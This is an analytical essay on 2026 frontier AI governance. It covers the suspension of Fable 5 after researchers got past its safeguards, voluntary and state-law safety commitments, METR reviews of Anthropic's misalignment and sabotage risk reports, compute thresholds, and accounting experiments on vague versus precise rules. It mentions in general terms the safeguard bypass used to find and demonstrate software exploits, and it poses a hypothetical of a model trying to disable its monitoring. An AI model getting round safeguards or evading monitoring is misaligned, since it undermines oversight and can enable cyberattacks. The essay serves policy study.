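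The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

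Others gave different explanations. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was mainly continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Outsiders could not check the reasons for the directive because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, the government had not published it.

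Officials also had to interpret the law broadly to cover the case. Export regulations restrict "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use certain controlled items. A model's answers arguably fit that definition, but another Lawfare analysis found it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. By sending the letter, the Commerce Department treated it as one.

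The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Other developers could see what had satisfied officials in this case but could not tell how much of it had been necessary.

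### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked for the limit. It had been previewing the model with officials for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve customers individually and allow only about 20 at first. General release followed on July 9. The 30-day period in the executive order covers the time before trusted partners receive a model, so it set no date for general release.

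Agencies were still writing the voluntary framework during these events. They finished it by August 4, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met at the White House and agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had decided not to publish it, and smaller developers were unhappy about that. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

| What a developer would want to know | What was public | What was not |
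|---|---|---|
| Does the review cover this model? | The review concerns advanced hacking abilities, and the NSA director decides | The tests and the threshold |
| How long will it take? | Up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners | When general release may follow |
| Who can use the model first? | "Trusted partners" chosen with the government | The criteria and the list |
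| When will officials block a release? | The order creates no licensing requirement | The June 12 letter and the standard behind it |

### Why critics call it licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, describes the result as a "de facto AI model licensing system". Adam Conner, who works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, had made the case at more length in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He also considers the program "voluntary" in name only because developers had seen what happened to Anthropic.

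The description fits Anthropic's case most literally. According to Lutnick's notice, "a license is no longer required" to export the models, which means one had been required before. OpenAI faced no such order, and Conner infers its motive from the timing. It may have complied because it feared the same treatment or wanted good relations with the government.

Conner's view extends beyond the administration's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the order as setting up an involuntary system of prior approval. But an ordinary licensing law would give applicants criteria to meet and a decision they could appeal. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have stopped a formal permit system, because neither the order nor any new statute provided a legal basis for one. An informal request is harder to challenge because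 a company that agrees to it has no formal order to contest in court.

The threat of export controls also outlasted the August agreement. In October, after several developers had signed the voluntary White House Accord, Pentagon official Emil Michael still thought export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### What the companies asked for

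Smith made the clearest complaint about missing rules. In a Fortune interview published on July 9, he spoke of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and added, "Without rules, businesses can't plan." But he did not think the government had been wrong to act. Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* that Smith believed officials had responded to a genuine security concern with the only tool they had. By his account, they first asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market and used export controls when it refused.

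Anthropic objected to both the decision and the procedure. It argued that a narrow way around a model's safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the controls ended, it called for rules "codified in strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

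The company began drafting one missing standard itself, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal would score a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on the last, because Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The overall severity would depend on the criteria's weights, which Anthropic had not yet proposed, and officials would still need to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model. Even so, the draft would give a company and the government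 definite criteria to argue about, and it would give developers a large part in writing the standard.

OpenAI publicly objected mainly that the government's process kept the best tools from users and businesses, and it did not want that process to become "the long-term default". Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news". *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes harsher criticism that other executives shared privately with Politico. They considered the administration's improvised approach more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed, and wanted a formal framework.

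### Vague rules or an unwelcome result

Most of the developers that spoke up did not welcome the arrangement, even though it fixed so little in advance. That is enough to reject the claim that developers simply like vague law. But a company that dislikes a decision will usually criticize the procedure too, and these decisions were expensive. If Anthropic lost $10 million in sales for each of the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, the total of $180 million would be 180 times the maximum fine for a first violation of California's law.

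Developers cooperated with the government under vague rules both before the rules had caused them any losses and after those losses had ended. Before June 12, the public did not know the threshold for review, but Smith welcomed the order and OpenAI had reportedly supported the earlier draft. By July 10, both companies' models were on sale and the criteria were still secret. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the companies and the government were praising each other for their collaboration. In August, the largest developers agreed to a framework that the public was not allowed to read.

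This pattern suggests that most of them cared more about the outcome than about the vagueness. But the August agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies at the meeting presumably learned more about the terms than outsiders did. A developer needs to know the rules to plan its own releases, but it gains little if its smaller rivals and critics know them too.

Smith's interview suggests the opposite, since he defended the decision to act against Fable 5 while criticizing the lack of rules. He defended it even though he had a business reason to condemn it, because Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models and lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

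Anthropic's June 10 plan, published two days before the directive, had already asked for a power to block dangerous releases, though with possible limits on the agency's discretion, so its request for a legal process wasn't just a reaction to losing. But a legal process could also have protected the company. The Commerce Department needed only a letter in June, while under the bill that Anthropic's staff later drafted, it would have had to go to court, and the Amazon report would almost certainly not have been enough.

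The arrangement was very adaptable because officials could change the secret threshold whenever they liked, yet Anthropic and Microsoft both wanted something more fixed. The need for adaptable law therefore explains little of their reaction, which fits better with Baker and Raskolnikov's prediction that large corporations will seek clarity, and with Anthropic's earlier objections to official discretion under SB 1047.

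There is no case of a developer losing a release under a clear, published standard to compare with, so nobody can tell how much of the anger in June was about secrecy and how much was about losing access to the market. The directive was also sudden and targeted a company already fighting the administration in court, so another developer might have reacted differently to the same vague powers.

Microsoft has since asked for a law that could supply that comparison. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that in October Smith called for global regulation with incident reports and an emergency brake. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on December 8 the company proposed letting American officials halt frontier releases by mid-2027. So Microsoft, at least, doesn't object to release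 restrictions as such. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly lead in the most advanced models, so officials would probably stop one of their releases first.

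## How broad commitments and fixed thresholds have held up

Microsoft directed its complaint about missing rules at the government. There is a longer record of how the companies themselves have acted under loosely worded duties. It begins in July 2023, when seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

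### The 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. The commitments gave no criteria for success, so the researchers used the original wording to define 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insiders who might steal model weights and whether its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, includes AI systems. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

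A company earned a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024. A zero can therefore mean that the company broke a promise, or that it kept the promise but had not published enough evidence by then.

The average company earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

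| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research societal risks, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models through internal and external red-teaming | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
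| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

There are two figures for model weights because the study gives Palantir no points in the text but full marks in the table. The top score is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent.

Vaguer promises did not score worse than concrete ones. Wang and colleagues single out the commitment on societal risks as the clearest case of vague wording, since companies "commit generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children. It scored slightly above the overall average, while the promise of bug bounties, one of the most concrete on the list, scored well below it.

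But a point for a vague promise is weaker evidence that the company kept it. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Scores also depended heavily on how demanding the researchers made each test. Twelve companies earned the point for advancing AI safety research, but only two earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams, which required evidence that the team had resources or authority.

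Vague promises were probably harder to score, too. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the study lists ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. That figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the vaguest commitments. The commitments also differ in cost and in how much a company can safely disclose. For example, a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, but not about a bug bounty. Because of these differences, eight averages are too few to isolate the effect of wording.

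The White House never defined what would count as meeting its commitments, so companies could decide for themselves when reporting their performance. Salesforce counted its bug bounty program toward the commitment without specifying that the program covered AI. Meta counted public documents about its models as information sharing, although Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Without a definition, neither company was clearly lying. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion and require companies to report what they have done.

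### How state law turns a promise into a duty

The commitments carried no penalty, even for a company that scored zero. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it departs from its own framework. A court would compare what the developer did with what it had written.

When a state can hold developers to their own promises, they have a reason to promise less, because specific promises are easier to enforce. Suppose one company promises to investigate within 24 hours any alert that a model has tried to disable its monitoring, while another promises to "respond appropriately". Both take three days. The state can prove the first company's violation from two timestamps, but for the second it has to argue that three days was inappropriate. The first company is therefore more likely to be penalized,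 even though its promise was more useful.

A dispute of roughly this kind arose within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behavior that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but maintained that it had complied. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accuses developers more generally of backsliding and of having "allegedly reinterpreted self-set safety requirements".

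No attorney general appears to have fined a developer under any of the three state laws. This is weak evidence about how enforceable the laws are, because New York's duties begin only in January 2027 and the Illinois audits in 2028, and a state may be investigating a case without announcing it. The size of the fines also limits what enforcement could achieve, since $1 million is too little, by the earlier penalty formula, to change a large developer's decision about an expensive safeguard.

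Some evidence suggests that companies promise less when a promise becomes law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin of Encode, who says Anthropic was the first developer to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. According to Calvin, this framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. California requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use, but a company can do that without promising anything a court could test. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility.

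Amodei also describes an opposing force. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer can gain from promising more than its rivals. But a voluntary policy brings that benefit as easily as a legally binding one, so competition for staff gives the developer little reason to put the stronger promise in the document that a court can enforce.

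### Which revisions were retreats

A developer can also avoid violating its framework by changing it first. Some changes fit the argument for adaptability because they reflect new knowledge and keep protection at least as strong. Others remove a limit shortly before it would have burdened the company.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities and committed the company to pausing if it could not provide them. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its third level of security had to protect against, about a week before releasing the first model to which it applied that level. Security staff may have had good reasons, since almost no company can stop a determined employee with deep access. Still, the timing suggests that the company fitted the requirement to the security it had ready.

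Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, was a larger change. Calvin charges that it abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei again defended the change as flexibility. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders can't test what the company believes.

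Anthropic's decision to drop the pause was a retreat, because it removed the part of the policy that worked as a safety threshold. Nothing the company had learned about testing models required the change. A better defense is that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals continue, but that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment.

Reporting under the policy has meanwhile improved. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against their users' or developer's intentions. The report was practice for possible future duties under the policy. Full risk reports followed in February and August 2026, with outside reviews of some sections. Outsiders now know far more about Anthropic's reasoning than they did when the policy contained a firm promise to pause.

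Other changes are harder to classify, because a new threshold can be stricter, looser or just easier to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic would have needed to revise thresholds it wrote before its models did much research anyway, but a company that revises a threshold as its models approach it has a conflict of interest.

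OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also moved in both directions. The first version, from December 2023, barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The April 2025 version allowed the release of highly capable models with sufficient safeguards and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI said so publicly. That clause has some justification, because holding back a model protects few people if an equivalent is already available. But a competitor's recklessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer, and if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

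OpenAI became stricter during 2026. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August. In November it introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. These changes look like adaptation, since they followed new evidence and slowed the company's work.

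ARI says that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its commitments over two years, and that no external standard stood in the way. This leaves out the revisions that made the frameworks stricter, but no external standard constrained those either. OpenAI was able to tighten its rules in November without anyone's permission and could loosen them the same way next year.

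### Testing four alignment commitments

A commitment is enforceable if an outsider can detect a breach, prove it and impose a consequence for it. The table applies that test to four promises that bear on whether models behave as their developers intend.

| Commitment | What would prove a breach | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House pledge: when red-teaming, give "significant attention" to whether a model can copy itself | Evidence that the company did no such testing, or almost none | Nobody with specific authority |
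| OpenAI, September 2026: slow or stop when going on would pose an "unacceptable safety risk" | Internal records in which OpenAI itself judged the risk unacceptable and went on | California's attorney general, if the promise is part of OpenAI's legally required framework |
| Anthropic, November 2026: wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Logs of such research within the 14 days | Outside evaluators could publish the breach, but not punish it |
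| White House Accord: hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | No auditor under contract on January 1 | The White House, through political pressure |

A breach of the 2023 pledge is hard to prove. An engineer could spend one afternoon asking a model to copy itself to another server, and the company could call that the significant attention the pledge required. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of covering all the risks listed in the pledge, but the companies had not promised to publish any. The pledge was also narrow. The version that the first seven companies signed applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so a developer that was always slightly behind might never have had to do anything.

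Lehane made OpenAI's promise in his September statement, adding that the company had slowed or stopped before and that its Preparedness Framework required it to do so. The August pause supports the first claim. But the promise depends on OpenAI's own view of which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are sufficient, and a one-day delay would count as slowing. If outside experts considered a model too dangerous and OpenAI disagreed, the company could release it without breaking the promise. To prove a breach, a prosecutor would need evidence such as a leaked memo showing that the safety team agreed with the experts and managers overruled it.

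Anthropic's 14-day wait is much more exact. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise that, for two weeks after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models. If logs record staff using the model on day nine to design a better training method, Anthropic has broken its promise. The promise is still open to some interpretation. Training has several stages, so the company decides when the 14 days start. Research on making models easier to supervise can also make them more capable, and staff could describe such a project either way.

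Someone outside Anthropic's management might see the log, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now has staff working inside the company. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees almost the same access to tools and systems as its own risk team, and kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it can end the commitment before breaking it.

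The wait also shows that a company could keep a precise commitment perfectly and change little. Häggström, a critic who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control. On that assumption, which is a guess, six waits of 14 days would delay the loss of control by 84 days. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, but he has not adopted it for Anthropic alone.

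The Accord's deadline is the easiest of the four to check. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Accord on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, with the possibility of legislation later. In December the White House added dates. The companies will have auditors by December 31, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

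On January 1, a journalist could check whether all six companies had complied by asking each for the name of its auditor, but the names would not show whether the auditors were any good. A company could comply by signing a contract on December 31 for a brief review of its paperwork, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Basu (2026) sums up the Accord's terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

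"Morally binding" means no court can enforce the deadline. The administration could enforce it in other ways, as it showed in June by using export controls, but a company can't know in advance whether missing the date would lead to a phone call or another directive.

The commitments that would be easiest to prove broken thus carry no legal penalty, while the one that could plausibly reach court is among the vaguest. Anthropic could attach a penalty to its own promise of a 14-day wait by including it in the framework it publishes under California law. Its lawyers would have a reason to advise against this, because a single documented violation could then cost the company up to $1 million.

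### What METR could judge without a safety threshold

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much an expert outsider can establish when nobody has set a limit on acceptable risk. In the 186-page report, Anthropic raises its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It supports the rating with a chain of claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is very unlikely.

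In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and asked only for minor changes.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

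The reviewers could say whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, which premise it depended on most, and what the public had not seen. But they had no basis for saying that Anthropic must do anything as a result. If a legal limit had been set between "very low" and "low", the change from one to the other would have triggered a duty. Without one, the company could accept every criticism and continue. The main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models improve, and without a threshold nobody can point to the model at which it stops being good enough.

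The report's section on automated research is a useful comparison because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold there. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The finding about the threshold is closer to one that someone could act on, but it would still be too uncertain to be a good basis for a fine. That uncertainty is partly due to the measurements, since the blog commentary reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

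Access to extensive internal data helped METR less than one might expect. METR based the November review on a longer investigation using this data, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind them, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

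*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify an accountant, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's reviews partly answer the objection about ties, because they included conclusions that were unwelcome to Anthropic, but they don't answer the objection about authority. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators, but a bank supervisor can stay even if the bank objects.

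Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, argues that companies' safety claims are still "too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove, so auditors have little to audit. For now, she would have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. This would help produce the knowledge needed to set a safety threshold, and it would expose plain failures sooner. The August report disclosed that one of Anthropic's classifiers had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. If the developer can miss a gap for that long, an attorney general reading public documents has little chance of finding it.

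### The record of compute thresholds

The standard objection to exact commitments is that they go out of date. Compute thresholds are the best test of that objection, because lawmakers have used the same two numbers since 2023. But these thresholds determine only whom a law covers, so their record is only indirect evidence about safety thresholds.

For most language models, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

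6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The model is therefore above the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer can do this calculation before training begins, and an official can check it afterwards from a few records, so these thresholds are easier to apply than any clause about "adequate" testing.

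The thresholds have also missed important models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that V3, the basis of its R1 model, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. A law that relied only on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would not have covered V3 or any company that built a similar model.

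This problem grows with time. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> after four years, which is below even the European threshold. Cheaper chips would also let more companies exceed 10<sup>26</sup> for ordinary products. A fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore miss more dangerous models and cover more harmless ones.

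Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, but its developer may argue otherwise, and the European Commission may designate a model below the line or change the number without new legislation. California counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes one loophole. From 2027, a state department will also recommend changes to the definition every year, though the legislature has to adopt them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used 10<sup>26</sup> operations to decide who had to report to the government, was the easiest of the three to change, and President Trump revoked it.

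The American compute threshold has changed very little. The 2023 order, the three state laws and the plan that ARI published in 2026 all use it. It may have lasted because it still works tolerably well, since ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* observes that only the largest training runs reach it. Lawmakers may also copy a familiar number because nobody wants to defend a new one. Either way, the companies are right that fixed numbers become outdated, but after three years of use the threshold's error is known, and a regulator could reduce it by adding a second test or reviewing the figure.

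Replacing the numerical threshold with a test of capabilities, as both Google and ARI eventually want, would cover an efficient model like R1. But it would give up the threshold's main advantage, which is that a developer can know whether the law applies before building and testing a model. It would also give developers a reason not to test thoroughly.

### A minimum standard that government can revise

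ARI's plan is meant to make one law both enforceable and adaptable. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold at fixed intervals.

Each developer would still write its own safety framework, but a federal regulator would set the minimum that every framework must meet. For each risk, including loss of control, the developer would have to explain why its tests were sufficient and name the test results or model behavior that would make it respond. The framework would also have to state when the developer would stop developing or using a model. A phrase like "unacceptable safety risk" would presumably fail that requirement unless the developer defined it.

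ARI would require both procedural and substantive audits. Accredited private firms could eventually take over the procedural ones, but ARI would never let them judge whether a framework is good enough, which it considers a matter of public policy. Government examiners would conduct both kinds of audit at first because there is no healthy market of independent evaluators. Later, the regulator would pay private evaluators from a fund that it controls and developers' fees finance, with a cap on how much of an evaluator's income could come from one company. These provisions address Gyges's objection about METR.

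The federal minimum could rise but not fall. New research might justify changing a technical requirement, but not lowering the margin of safety from the previous cycle. Under this rule, if the minimum had included a pause commitment, Anthropic could not have dropped its own.

ARI's proposal would let senior officials halt a model immediately in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's leaked draft would have required officials to go to court first. ARI's proposed law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which is a stronger guard against outdated rules than any in the companies' June plans.

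The plan's weak point, which Cotra identifies, is that a regulator must be able to measure the margin of safety to forbid lowering it, and nobody can yet do that for loss of control. Suppose the first standard requires 10,000 test conversations to look for deception, and researchers later find that 500 well-chosen ones reveal more. Under the rule against backsliding, the regulator would have to show that switching leaves the public no less safe, so a cautious official might keep the less effective test.

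ARI's best answer is that much of a standard can concern what companies do. Officials can require a company to monitor its internal models, keep the logs and stop work while a dispute over a safeguard is unresolved, all without a theory of misalignment. The plan would also have developers report on how far AI systems are automating their research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change. The reports would include measures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI-produced work that a person reviewed. It would be fairly easy to prove that such a figure was false, though the figures would not show whether a model was safe.

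## Experiments and experience from other regulated industries

Frontier AI laws are too new to show how broad and exact duties affect a company's behavior over many years. Accountants, banks, brokers and aircraft makers have worked under both kinds for decades, and researchers have tested accountants' responses to each in controlled experiments.

### What accountants do with a vague standard

For years, American and international accounting standards used different wording to determine how companies should record leases. A company that leases a machine for most of its working life has in effect bought it with borrowed money. Recording the lease as a "capital lease" puts both the machine and the debt on the company's balance sheet, but recording it as an "operating lease" keeps the debt off and makes the company look financially stronger. The American standard required a capital lease when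 the term covered at least 75 percent of the machine's useful life, while the international standard required one when the term covered "the major part" of it.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked chief financial officers to apply a more or less precise standard in two experiments. Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), a consulting firm's review, describes a sample of nearly 100 American executives who judged hypothetical leases. Those who applied the less precise standard were less likely to choose the flattering accounting treatment. They also agreed with one another more, although a common objection to principles is that people apply them inconsistently.

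An executive can defend classifying a lease as an operating lease under a precise standard by pointing to the number, but an auditor or regulator may later reject a judgment made under a vague standard. Agoglia and colleagues found that worry about this second-guessing helped explain the result, as did greater attention to the lease's economic substance.

They also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee made executives less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the vague one. Internal oversight may add little when executives already fear an outside challenge. But under the American state laws on frontier AI, no official decides whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so developers have much less reason to fear such a challenge.

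Other experiments had similar results. *Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact*, a study of American auditors' decisions, found that 114 experienced auditors were more willing under rules than under principles to let clients manage their earnings, or adjust them to look better. In a 2018 experiment by Peytcheva, participants had a financial incentive to classify an animal in a photograph as a rabbit instead of a duck. When the picture was clear, it made no difference whether they had exact or general guidelines. When it was ambiguous, fewer participants chose the rabbit under general guidelines than under exact ones. This is encouraging for principles in AI, where test results are often ambiguous, but AI developers can choose which tests to run, while the participants could not choose which picture they were shown.

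Real companies have also worked around the exact lease rule. Imhoff and Thomas (1988) found that after American standard setters introduced it, companies that had relied heavily on capital leases cut them and took on more operating leases. An airline could lease a plane with a 20-year life for 14 years and 9 months, just under 74 percent of that life, and keep the debt off its balance sheet. Similarly, a developer facing a legal limit of 40 percent on a biological weapons test could adjust a model until it scored 39 percent.

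### When the effect reverses

These results depend partly on what the company rewards. In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues gave a similar lease task to 135 senior finance staff, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh. The fictional company was slightly short of the profit that analysts expected, and an operating lease would close the gap. Some participants read that executives could sell their company stock at any time, and others read that executives had to hold it for at least five years.

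Participants rated their decision from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease). Under the vague standard, the average rating fell from 6.9 when executives could sell at once to 5.1 when they had to wait. Under the precise standard, it rose by 0.8, a change that could be due to chance. With long-term incentives, the precise standard produced the more cautious accounts.

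Hunter and colleagues suggest that staff with a long-term goal think less about how a regulator will view this year's profit and more about keeping debt off the balance sheet for years, which the vague standard gives them room to do. The study also found no sign in any condition that fear of regulators explained participants' choices, which weakens one of the main explanations for the earlier result. Attention to the economics of the lease helped explain their choices only when incentives were short-term.

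It is unclear which group frontier developers resemble. A developer might release a model for a short-term reason, such as winning customers this quarter, or a long-term one, such as a belief that it must lead the field for the next decade. A vague duty might restrain a developer with short-term motives but let one with long-term motives justify what it already wants to do.

Hopkins (2019), in *Discussion of Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting*, objects that the study treats precision and the choice between principles and rules as the same thing. An accounting standard can be precise and still follow from a general principle. The objection matters less for AI law than for debates about whole accounting systems, because the dispute in AI law is often about whether to put a number in a particular clause.

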